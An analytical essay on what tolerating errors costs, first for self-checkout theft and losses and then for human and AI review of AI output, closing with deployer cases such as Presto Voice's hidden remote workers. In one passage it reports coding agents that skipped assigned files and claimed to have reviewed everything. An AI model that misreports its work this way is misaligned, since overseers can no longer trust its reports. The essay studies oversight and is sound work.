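The University of Leicester reported that store losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after self-checkout was installed. Everseen, which sells cameras for catching checkout losses, cites the study in *Retail Shrink Statistics* (2026) and adds that the 22% comes from eight grocery retailers and 1,300 test stores and equals 0.26 percentage points of sales. The press coverage doesn't include the 0.26, so for now the more useful number depends on a vendor's reading of the study. It is at least plausible, because with 41% of sales going through the machines, the loss in the 2018 videos would be 0.18% of store sales and the 2018 rule of thumb would give 0.41%.

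The study also compared stores with and without self-checkout, and The Grocer reported that losses were 33% higher in those with it. Other changes that year, such as a general rise in shoplifting, can skew a before-and-after comparison, and differences in location or customers can skew a comparison between stores. Because the two methods are prone to different errors and both found a substantial increase, the machines very probably do cause losses, but the size of the effect is less certain. It also varies widely by retailer, store type and customers, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026), so an average is a poor guide for any one chain.

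At least one number from the study has probably reached the public incomplete. Everseen reports that loss increases by 0.030% to 0.048% for every additional 1% of transactions that move to self-checkout. Dremin, who writes a retail newsletter, reads this as a percentage of the store's total sales. On that reading, a store with 54% of its transactions at self-checkout would lose 1.6% to 2.6% of its sales through the machines, at least six times the average first-year rise. The top of that range is higher than the 1.96% that Everseen gives for shrink from all causes in UK stores with self-checkout.

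The study couldn't establish how much of the loss is theft, and retailers' estimates ranged from 6% to 80%. Staff in the 2022 survey, who see the customers, guessed 51% on average. The 2018 researchers obtained one grocer's list of 486,000 items that handheld-scanner users had failed to scan. Reusable carrier bags were the most common, and 20-bottle packs of Budweiser ranked highest by value. The retailer thought the packs' multiple barcodes might explain the unscanned beer, in which case most of those failures were honest mistakes. Fixing the barcodes could prevent such mistakes but wouldn't stop deliberate theft.

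### Have losses grown since 2018?

Two trade publications reported the same study differently. The Grocer reported that self-checkout losses had increased as a percentage of total store sales since 2018. Convenience Store reported that total losses were no higher than in 2018 and took this as a sign that the industry was learning to manage the machines.

Both may be right about different quantities. In figures that Dremin attributes to the study, losses rose from 0.44% of self-checkout sales in 2018 to 0.46% in 2024, but from 0.12% to 0.28% of all store sales. Dremin's newsletter is weak evidence, but the 0.44% matches the 2018 study and Everseen also gives the 0.46%. On these figures, the loss rate at the machines has barely changed, but far more sales go through them. The store-wide figures are less reliable, because losing 0.28% of all sales at a rate of 0.46% would require 61% of sales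 to go through the machines, not 41%. Perhaps different retailers supplied the two numbers.

A retailer that tracked only its failure rate would have seen almost no change while its losses more than doubled. Each extra self-checkout transaction also saves some cashier time, so the higher losses aren't necessarily bad.

### The retailer's sum

Missed scans cost the shop 2.5 to 12 cents per transaction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cashier costs €18 an hour including employment taxes, or half a cent per second, and spends 90 seconds on each small basket, including payment and the wait for the next customer. The cashier's time then costs 45 cents per basket, so accepting the missed scans looks cheaper than paying a cashier.

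But the shop also has to pay someone to watch the machines, and missed scans aren't its only loss. An example store has €20 million in annual sales, with 41% going through self-checkout in baskets averaging €20, or 410,000 self-checkout transactions a year. One attendant works 14 hours a day, 360 days a year, at a cashier's wage. The extra loss is assumed to be 0.26% of sales, the average first-year rise, which comes from stock counts and so includes walkaways.

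| | Hours a year | Euros a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cashier time saved | 10,250 | 184,500 |
| Time of one attendant | −5,040 | −90,720 |
| Net labour saving | 5,210 | 93,780 |
| Extra stock loss | | −52,000 |
| Left to pay for the machines | | 41,780 |

The store comes out ahead if the machines cost less than about €42,000 a year to buy, run and repair. Not counting that cost, it breaks even when the extra loss reaches 0.47% of total sales, or 23 cents per self-checkout transaction.

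Fairly small changes to the figures would reverse the answer. If the cashiers took 60 seconds per basket instead of 90, the net labour saving would be about €32,000, well below the extra loss. At about 70 seconds, the saving would only equal the extra loss, even before counting the price of the machines. A lower wage would also reduce the saving. With the other figures unchanged, the extra loss cancels the saving at a wage of about €10 an hour.

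The losses could also be worse than average. Under the 2018 rule of thumb they would be €82,000, leaving less than €12,000 for the machines. Walkaways could be enough to push losses past the break-even point of 23 cents per transaction. In the 2025 survey by ECR Retail Loss, retailers typically reported walkaway losses of 0.3% to 0.7% of self-checkout sales, or 6 to 14 cents on a €20 basket. Missed scans bring the total to between 8.5 and 26 cents. Other mistakes hardly matter. Customers who pick the wrong item from the on-screen menu cost the store about 0.3 cents per transaction.

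Everseen reports 90 walkaways for every 10,000 additional transactions. If that rate and the study's average of €88 per walkaway applied to this store, walkaways would cost it 79 cents per transaction, more than three times the break-even loss, and self-checkout would be unprofitable. But that loss would be about 4% of the store's self-checkout sales, far more than the retailers in the 2025 survey typically report. Many of those 90 customers may have left without the goods or had much smaller baskets, so a manager who multiplied the two averages without checking could scrap a profitable system.

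Grabango, a checkout-technology company, gives another high estimate. CSP Daily News' *Theft With Self-Checkout Amounts to 3.5% of Sales* reports the company's finding that self-checkout loses more than 16 times as much as traditional cashiers. At 3.5%, the example store would lose €287,000 a year through its machines. Grabango developed a rival to self-checkout, and its figure is more than seven times the 0.46% from the 2026 study. The comparison with cashiers is still useful because they miss items too, so only the difference between the two kinds of checkout should count as a loss from self-checkout.

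The loss per missed item also depends on what the shopper would otherwise have done. Someone who forgot to scan a €2.50 item would have paid for it, so the shop loses €2.50. A thief who would never have bought it costs the shop only the wholesale price. A shop whose losses come mostly from theft may therefore overstate them if it counts missed items at their shelf price.

The table leaves out some costs. Unscanned goods make the stock records wrong, so the shop doesn't reorder in time and loses later sales. The 2018 researchers couldn't put a number on this loss. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Self-Checkout a Failed Experiment?*, Santiago Gallino of the Wharton business school points out that without cashiers, staff also no longer hear whether customers found what they wanted. But self-checkout also keeps some customers who would go elsewhere if they had to queue for a cashier.

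### Between full staffing and none

So far the store has had one attendant and accepted whatever that person missed. A second attendant all day would cost another €90,720, more than the entire extra loss, so the store would lose money on the hire even if the pair caught everything. A second attendant for the three busiest hours would cost about €19,400 and would have to prevent 37% of the loss to pay for itself. That could be worthwhile if most of the losses happen when the store is crowded.

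Other controls cost less than an extra employee. On-screen prompts to rescan an item succeed more than 80% of the time once they appear, but the system must first notice the missed scan. The University of Leicester credits missed-scan detection with only a 9% reduction in losses. In the example store, that would save under €5,000 a year if the 9% applies to the extra loss, or about €26,000 if it applies to all shrink. Screens that show shoppers live footage of themselves reduced losses by 12%.

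Most missed-scan technology can't catch walkaways, because the customer has scanned everything but leaves without paying. One retailer installed exit gates and saw walkaways fall by 28%. Its store losses also fell by 30 to 40 basis points over 12 months, which is more than the average store loses by installing self-checkout. The reduction in walkaways can explain only part of that. If walkaways cost 0.3% to 0.7% of self-checkout sales, and self-checkout accounts for 41% of total sales, preventing 28% of walkaways saves only 3 to 8 basis points. The gates may also have deterred other thieves, the retailer may have had unusually high losses, or something else may have changed during the year.

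Training the attendants also appears to work well. According to Everseen, the 2026 study found that shrink fell by 23 basis points after enhanced training, which would save a store with €20 million in sales €46,000 a year. Attendants responded to alerts 30% faster and scanned far more of the large items that customers leave in their trolleys. Everseen has no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefit, since it sells cameras rather than training. However, 23 basis points is nearly all of the average first-year loss, and few stores should expect to recover that much.

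Staff training has plenty of room for improvement. In the 2022 staff survey, 35% had received only an hour or so of training before they started, and about a third said their training didn't cover loss prevention. Those with longer training were more likely to say they could cope. But staff were judging their own work, and confident or better-run stores may also train their staff for longer, so the survey can't show how much loss the training prevented.

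The staff were clearer about the number of machines. Some 84% thought that one attendant should watch between one and six, but 38% were watching seven or more. Managers whom ECR interviewed in 2018 roughly agreed with the staff, suggesting five or six. A few local governments have begun to set such ratios by law. Almost all the staff (96%) also thought that additional colleagues would be effective, but employees have their own reasons to want more help, and nobody had asked them to weigh the extra wages against the lost stock.

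Attendants don't divide their attention evenly between machines. According to Everseen, every 10,000 additional self-checkout transactions bring about 1,000 more calls for help, and staff take an average of 2.27 seconds longer to react. In the example store, that would be about eight calls an hour on average and many more at busy times. Staff in the 2022 survey also dealt with age checks, security tags and weight alerts many times an hour. While they approve a bottle of wine at one machine, they can't watch the others. The catch rate d therefore falls as the shop gets busier and there are more errors to catch.

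Retailers can also reduce the work by limiting how many items customers bring to the machines. Target, a large US chain, restricted self-checkout to ten items or fewer in 2024. If shoppers at fixed machines made mistakes as often as those with handheld scanners in the 2018 study, about 17% of ten-item baskets would contain an error, compared with 60% of 50-item baskets. A customer who leaves without paying for ten items also takes much less than one who does so with a full trolley.

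These gains may not last, because a control that works in a 12-month trial could become less effective once customers learn how it works. Convenience Store reports that some retailers expect shoppers to adapt by switching barcodes, stacking products to hide them from the cameras, or making payments fail.

### Dollar General's reversal

Dollar General, an American discount chain, decided it had accepted too much loss and removed self-checkout from about 12,000 stores in 2024, according to TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026). Dremin quotes the company's chief executive, Todd Vasos, as admitting it had relied "too much" on the machines, which left small stores with few staff exposed to shoplifting. The company then reported lower shrink quarter after quarter into 2026.

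Removing self-checkout can't explain all of Dollar General's improvement in shrink, because shrink also improved in about 6,500 stores that had never had the machines. The company had other changes under way too. It cut its product range, which gives staff less stock to keep track of and may have reduced losses in every store.

Theft was falling elsewhere too. US retailers reported 12.4% less shoplifting in 2025 than in 2024, according to *Retail Theft Evolves as Shoplifting Declines but Fraud Schemes Evolve* (O'Bannon, 2026). The 66 companies surveyed accounted for 31.6% of US retail sales, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NRF Study*, so the figure reflects more than a few chains. Target kept its self-checkouts, with the ten-item limit, and Everseen reports that Target's shrink was back to pre-pandemic levels by early 2026.

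Dremin reports that Dollar General removed self-checkout machines completely from 300 of its stores with the highest shrink (inventory losses). Losses tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whatever the owner does, so those 300 stores would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

A better test would compare the fall in shrink at stores that removed self-checkout with the fall at stores that never had it. If, hypothetically, shrink fell by 100 basis points in the first group and 60 in the second, removal would account for about 40. This assumes that shrink would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, which is doubtful if the company had put self-checkout where theft was already rising. The company's overall figures can't separate the effect of removal from that of other changes, so they are poor evidence of how much self-checkout had been costing it.

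The decision may still have been right. A small shop needs someone on duty whether or not it has self-checkout, so the machines save less labour than they would in a busy supermarket. If the only employee is stocking shelves at the back, nobody is watching the machines. Dollar General could easily have been above its break-even loss while a supermarket with the same machines was below its own. Food Trade News (2025) takes a similar view of the whole industry, arguing that the technology worked but that retailers assumed "perfect behavior, perfect supervision" when they rolled it out so widely.

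Other retailers have pulled back for reasons that have little to do with theft. Booths, a grocery chain in northern England, removed self-checkout from 26 of its 28 stores, partly because it sells a lot of loose produce and bakery goods without barcodes, which made the machines slow and frustrating to use. TechSpot reports that 36% of 340 retailers surveyed in 2026 planned to invest in self-checkout, down seven percentage points from the year before. Customers still choose the machines for more than half of transactions where they have the option.

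### Why a shop can do this sum

Although the figures are disputed, a retailer can work out roughly what tolerating self-checkout losses costs, because the losses are small, frequent, measurable and borne mostly by the retailer. Losses from AI errors may lack one or more of these features.

Small losses let a shop learn from its mistakes. If it misjudges how often self-checkout fails for a few months, it loses some stock and can then add attendants or remove the machines, as Dollar General did. An AI system that approves a dangerous prescription or deletes a company's records can do more damage with that one error than it has saved in years.

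Missed scans also give a shop plenty of evidence, because they happen in at least one transaction in 100. A store with 410,000 self-checkout transactions a year would have more than 4,000 of them. An AI system that makes one error in a million cases would probably make none in 410,000.

Retailers can measure self-checkout errors by having an employee rescan everything in a basket and compare the result with the receipt. Many haven't paid for enough of these checks, but they could. It is much harder to tell whether an AI system was right to reject a job applicant, because nobody sees how that person would have done the job. Two careful reviewers might disagree, and more reviewing wouldn't necessarily settle it.

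The shop also pays for most of its losses itself, which gives it a reason to look for errors. The exceptions are whatever it passes on in higher prices and harms to others, such as police calls and wrongly accused shoppers. The example store breaks even when its extra losses reach 0.47% of sales. If someone else paid nine-tenths of those losses and nothing else changed, the machines would keep saving the store money until the losses reached 4.7% of sales. Below that level, a manager who looked only at the store's accounts would see no reason to hire another attendant.

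## What does human review of AI cost, and how much does it catch?

Companies that use AI for office work need to know the cost per check, c, and the catch rate, d, but published figures for either are scarce. The most useful ones come from small experiments in which the researchers already knew which outputs were wrong.

### The price of a check

Most of these experiments report how long a check takes rather than how much it costs. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web-browsing AI agent had answered questions correctly. They could read the agent's record of its steps and look things up themselves. They took a little under four minutes per answer, with a reminder at five minutes. At $30 an hour, a four-minute check costs $2, the same as in the refund example.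 With a doctor or lawyer at $150 an hour, it would cost $10.

Longer pieces of work take longer to check. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster than experts, not counting the time an expert needs to review the result. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates from GDPval's figures that review time alone limits the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times, so a check takes about 28% as long as doing the job by hand. When experts also redo the work that fails, the speedup falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. GPT-5 is well behind current models, but a more accurate model wouldn't raise the 3.6 limit unless people could also review its work faster.

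A review can also be expensive compared with the error it might prevent. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied content moderation, where a model decides whether a post breaks the rules. They calculated the cost of a review from the reviewer's time and hourly rate, and the cost of an error from the customers the company expected to lose. In their experiments, a review cost about 64% as much as an uncaught error. At that price, even a perfect review is worth paying for only when the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. In one data set, the models got 10% to 20% of posts wrong, so reviewing every post would have cost at least three times as much as the errors. The estimated cost of an error leaves out any harm to the people who see the posts.

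### How much do people have to read?

A company can spend less on review by checking only the doubtful cases, if it can identify them. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) estimated the *review burden* of AI tools on six tasks from regulated finance. Review burden is the share of a tool's output that a person must inspect to keep the remaining errors within a set limit, in this case 1%. The tasks were extracting fixed fields from fund documents, screening names against a list, reconciling balances, classifying clients under EU rules, summarising long filings and comparing several filings with each other.

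Models from four families did each task in three ways. In the plain version, the model just did the task. In the second version, it also had to cite a passage and state its confidence for each item, and say when the document didn't contain an answer. The third version added a self-check, where the model checked its output against the source and corrected it. Running each of the 72 configurations three times produced 5,093 scored items.

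Of the 72 configurations, 57 could get one case entirely right in one run, which is roughly what a manager sees at a product demonstration. Only 32 met Ahuja's standard for everyday use, which required 99% accuracy, the same output every time, real citations, and a stated confidence that helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

Ahuja then set a confidence threshold for review on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

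| Version | Accuracy | Output to review | Errors stayed within 1% | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 configurations | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| The same plus a self-check | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The 100% figure comes from the method. A plain tool gives the reviewer no basis for choosing which items to check, so Ahuja has the reviewer read everything. A company could review less. With 3.8% of items wrong, a perfect reviewer who read a random 74% of them would leave errors in about 1%. On field extraction the tools made no errors, and a random sample of 300 items with no errors would show that the error rate was probably below 1%. Citations and stated confidence seem to save a good deal of reading, but less than the drop from 100% to 49% suggests.

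The self-check took 2.3 times as long as the plain version and apparently reduced review by another five percentage points. Ahuja singles it out as the version that broke the error limit, but it did so in only one more configuration than the version without a self-check, which could easily be chance. A better reason to doubt the saving is that even a reviewer who knew in advance where the errors were would have had to inspect 47% of the self-checked output, but the thresholds selected only 44%. Some of the apparent saving therefore probably came from reviewing too little.

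Ahuja is an independent researcher working alone, and the documents for four of the six tasks were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. No configuration met the full standard on the two tasks that used real filings. On the summaries, when a right item was compared with a wrong one, the model's stated confidence was higher for the right one only 52% of the time on average, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

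Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, a hospital would have to send clinicians 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Over 100,000 cases, clinicians would have to review 9,600 more answers with GPT-5.4, which would take 640 hours at four minutes each.

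The gap arises because the hospital in this study chooses which answers to review by the system's stated confidence, and some systems' confidence is more informative than others'. Some systems also state very few distinct levels of confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five across all its answers, which leaves few possible thresholds for review. Reviewing 30% of cases is a lot for a gain of less than four percentage points, partly because Chatrath and colleagues aimed five points above the target when choosing each threshold, to be reasonably sure of meeting it on new cases.

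Neither study included human reviewers. Ahuja assumes that reviewers correct every error they inspect. If they caught fewer than about 74% of errors, the plain tool would exceed the 1% limit even with full review. Chatrath and colleagues assume that clinicians are right 90% of the time, so review cannot raise the combined system's accuracy above 90%. Under that assumption, reviewing a random answer from Sonnet 5 would raise the chance that it is right by 17.5 percentage points. If clinicians were right only 80% of the time, the gain would be 7.5 points, and the hospital would need more than twice as many random reviews for the same improvement.

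### How many errors do reviewers catch?

People who did the checking missed around half of the errors. In the experiment with the web-browsing agent, half of the answers were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results imply that participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with the agent's ordinary display, and also 13 of 24 with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With only 12 participants, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 70%.

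The new display did help in other ways. Participants wrongly rejected two of 24 correct answers with the old display and none with the new one, and the average time to reject a wrong answer fell from 271 seconds to 230. However, when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. A manager who judged the display by reviewers' speed and confidence would think it had improved the catch rate.

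Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write short programs with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic tests but broke one of the stated requirements. Participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five.

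Programming skill seemed to matter. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went to fixing it. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded, so keystrokes would be a poor measure of oversight.

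In the refund example, the break-even failure rate is 2% with a perfect reviewer, 3.7% with one who catches 54% of errors, and 5.1% with one who catches 39%.

Noticing an error doesn't always lead to a correction. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, users asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of the three found the right answer.

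*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of choosing which answers to review, using 720 answers, half of them wrong, and enough time to review 144. When reviewers were given the answers most likely to be wrong, nearly all 144 were wrong, but the source documents were clear enough to correct only about 43. When the selection also considered how severe each error was and how easy it would be to correct, the number of correctable errors rose to 102. In one run, this second method selected 56 of the 60 answers with a wrong number, but none of the 60 that overstated the scope of their evidence. The test used rules to decide which errors were correctable, so human reviewers might do better or worse.

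### Why catch rates fall as systems improve

Errors were common in these experiments, which probably made them easier to catch. Systems that companies would want to use make errors much less often, and there are several reasons to expect reviewers to miss a larger share of them.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated output and discount evidence against it. In another study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, which suggests that an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between the two displays.

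The bias can be small. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made an identification themselves before seeing an AI system's advice. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was 9.0% in a sample of the general public and 3.9% in a sample from West Point, the US military academy. Reviewers usually see the AI's answer first, and having them reach their own answer beforehand would mean paying them to do most of the job. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A rate measured in one workplace may therefore not apply to another.

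Fatigue is another reason reviewers miss errors. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites well-documented evidence that people monitoring for a signal are more likely to miss it as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention to them. Some people avoid the long watch, like the software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), who did little monitoring while their agents worked and mostly reviewed the results afterwards.

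Over months or years, reviewers may also lose the skill to do the work they check. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more work, its operator gets less practice for the rare occasions when it fails.

People can miss far more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even when they have no AI system to trust. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of them, even though they knew the proportion in advance. When cancerous cells were more common, the students missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms. People seem to want stronger evidence before calling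 something dangerous when nearly everything they see is harmless.

When Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students, the miss rate at 10% went up, because the average student was already slightly more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it. A company could catch more errors by acting whenever any one of the seven raised an alarm, but this would require seven reviews per case and produce many more false alarms.

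The coding experiment hints at how quickly attention can fade. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, and the second result comes from only six people, but a reviewer of a good system might see a hundred correct cases between errors.

Reviewers may also have a good reason to check less. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who has looked for V minutes at a case with failure rate p has a chance of

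p × e^(−V/T)

that an error is present and still unfound, where T is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Another minute of looking is worthwhile only while that chance, multiplied by the saving from a catch and divided by T, is greater than the cost of the minute. If an uncaught error costs L minutes of later work and a caught one takes R minutes to fix, the best point to stop leaves an error rate of

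T / (L − R).

This rate doesn't depend on p. Suppose T is 5 minutes, L is 600 and R is 10. A reviewer who makes the best use of time will let errors through in 0.85% of cases whether the system's error rate is 10% or 2%, but will spend about 12 minutes on each case at 10% and about 4 minutes at 2%. The catch rate falls from 92% to 58%, though the reviewer hasn't become careless. Improving the system reduces review time but not the share of cases with uncaught errors, until the system's own error rate drops below 0.85% and the reviewer stops checking.

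That result assumes the reviewer knows the system's true failure rate, p. If p is above 8.5% and the reviewer believes it is a tenth of its true value, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per case, but the extra errors leave everyone worse off by 33.5 minutes overall. A reviewer who believes the failure rate is ten times higher than it is wastes only about 7 minutes. The exact figures depend on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, but too much trust also makes a reviewer faster and less accurate under other assumptions.

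A falling catch rate lowers the value of a check (p × d × L), whatever the cause. The next table uses invented catch rates and an error that costs $100.

| Failure rate | Catch rate | Loss prevented per check | Loss prevented if the catch rate stayed at 80% | Errors left in 10,000 checked cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | $8.00 | $8.00 | 200 |
| 3% | 60% | $1.80 | $2.40 | 120 |
| 1% | 40% | $0.40 | $0.80 | 60 |

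From the first row to the last, the failure rate falls by 90% and the value of a check falls by 95%. At a failure rate of 3%, a company that still believed its reviewers caught 80% of errors would think a check was worth more than its $2 price, when it was losing 20 cents on each one. If the company stopped checking, the errors that got through would rise from 120 to 300. That may save money, but it doesn't help a company that has promised to stay below a certain error rate.

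A company can measure its catch rate by planting known errors among the cases reviewers check, and this may also raise the rate. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. People also labeled images with known answers, mixed in with the rest, and received feedback on those. They missed fewer of the cancerous cells that needed labels when half of the known images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. Each planted case adds a check, and reviewers who expect more errors will also raise more false alarms.

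### Less human reading, more cancers found

The strongest evidence that companies can safely reduce human work comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026, The Lancet) reports on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI system scored each scan for risk, and a second radiologist read only the highest-scoring scans. Interim results showed that this reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

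The radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the pairs of radiologists who worked without it, and they raised no more false alarms than the pairs did. Cancers found between screenings, which include those the radiologists missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, although that difference could be due to chance.

This trial is much better evidence than a laboratory study with 12 or 36 participants. It is also a reason not to apply the students' results to trained professionals, because the radiologists found most of the cancers even though fewer than one in 100 screened women has the disease. But the trial compared radiologists with and without AI support, so it doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught, or what would happen if nobody read the low-risk scans.

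How the hospitals reduced the work probably matters. They removed the second reader from the scans least likely to show cancer and kept at least one radiologist on every scan. A company that cuts its review team by 44% and tells the remaining reviewers to work faster shouldn't expect the same result.

### Can another AI do the checking?

In *One note in three* (2026), using AI to find and verify errors in 565 AI-written medical notes cost about $530 in model calls, or 94 cents per note. That would buy less than two minutes of a person's time at $30 an hour. The first stage raised many false alarms, and the verification stage rejected about nine in ten of the suspected errors. The share of notes with a suspected error ranged from 28% to 97% when only the standard of review changed.

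AI reviewers can also find many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so most of the errors that any one system missed were found by another. This result is more encouraging than those of the forecasting and legal tests, in which different models tended to make the same mistakes.

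All seven errors that no system found were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Adding another reviewer of the same kind might not catch such omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also accumulate when a company pools the findings of several reviewers.

A checker often has the same information as the system it checks, so it can make the same mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They conclude that an independent judge who read the unused evidence could have caught many of the errors. However, they analysed the runs with an AI model that, unlike an ordinary reviewer, had the information that every run had failed.

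Plausible errors are harder for AI reviewers to catch, as they are for people. In one study that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. In another, coding agents skipped some of their assigned files in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the skipped files.

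Lijo found that an AI reviewer can also check too little because it relies too much on the other system. One model checked the figures in briefs that another model had drafted from company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

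Agreement between models can hide an error completely. One of Ahuja's answer keys was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third appeared perfect because its answers contained the same error as the key. All the automatic checks passed, and Ahuja found the problem only because a result looked implausible.

An AI reviewer may therefore be more useful for choosing what people review than for replacing them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect and people reviewed only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors. When people also did some ordinary review of other cases, 25 met it. When people reviewed only flagged cases, just 21 met it even if the AI flagged every error it could detect.

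In the refund example, suppose the system decides 2% of 10,000 claims wrongly. Having a person who catches 80% of errors check every decision costs $20,000 and saves $16,000. Suppose instead that an AI reviewer checks every decision first, at 5 cents each, and catches half of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct decisions. It passes 590 decisions to the person, 100 of them wrong. The two reviews together cost $1,680 and save $8,000, ignoring the cost of any correct decisions that the person overturns. Errors make up 17% of what the person reads instead of 2%, which should make them easier to spot.

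But the other 100 errors are among the 9,410 claims that the AI reviewer passed, and no person will see them. If the company spends $1,000 to have a person read a random 500 of those claims, the sample will contain about five of the errors, and the person will probably find four. Finding four errors would barely reduce the company's losses, but without such a sample it has no direct way to learn what both systems are missing.

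## What have deployers done when AI errors cost them money?

When a fast-food drive-through gets an order wrong, the restaurant has to remake the meal, the queue slows, and it may lose the customer. The restaurant bears most of that loss, much as a shop does when an item goes unscanned. Drive-throughs and Amazon's checkout-free shops are therefore a fair test of whether companies pay for human checks when the checks are worth the money. In both cases, many people supported the AI, and the companies later changed how much they used that support.

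Comparing the cost of errors with the cost of reviewers only loosely explains these companies' decisions, and none of them appears to have published the two figures together. A shortage of cash, the speed of service and the size of the business seem to have mattered at least as much as the error rate.

### The people behind Presto Voice

Presto Automation, a Californian provider, sold a system called Presto Voice to restaurants, the deployers, to take drive-through orders. According to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the SEC, the US financial-markets regulator, the version that Presto launched in September 2022 couldn't complete a customer's order without a human worker. Software turned the customer's words into text, a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and the software read a confirmation back to the customer.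 A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a worker to enter about 70% of orders.

Presto told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%, but it counted only takeovers by the restaurant's own staff as interventions and ignored the remote workers. In January 2023 one executive complained to colleagues that the company was quoting such figures when the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its statements only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. It settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to commit no further violations but, taking the company's finances into account, imposed no fine.

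Presto Automation's *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to investors, gives a corrected non-intervention rate of 85% on average, with 95% or more at only some restaurants. Restaurant staff therefore had to take over about one order in seven, even though remote workers entered every order at most of these restaurants.

Presto knew how much its software depended on people, but a restaurant couldn't have worked this out from its own error rate. Suppose the software alone would get 30% of orders wrong and the remote workers corrected nine-tenths of those. The restaurant would see an error rate of 3%. A manager might reasonably decide that this needs no supervision, but that decision would be sound only while the remote workers stayed.

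### What happened when the money ran short

In its report for the last quarter of 2023, Presto Automation included the cost of the remote workers in a category that totaled $1.3 million, without giving a separate figure for them. The company's operating loss that quarter was $19.9 million, so dismissing all of them would have reduced the loss by less than 7%.

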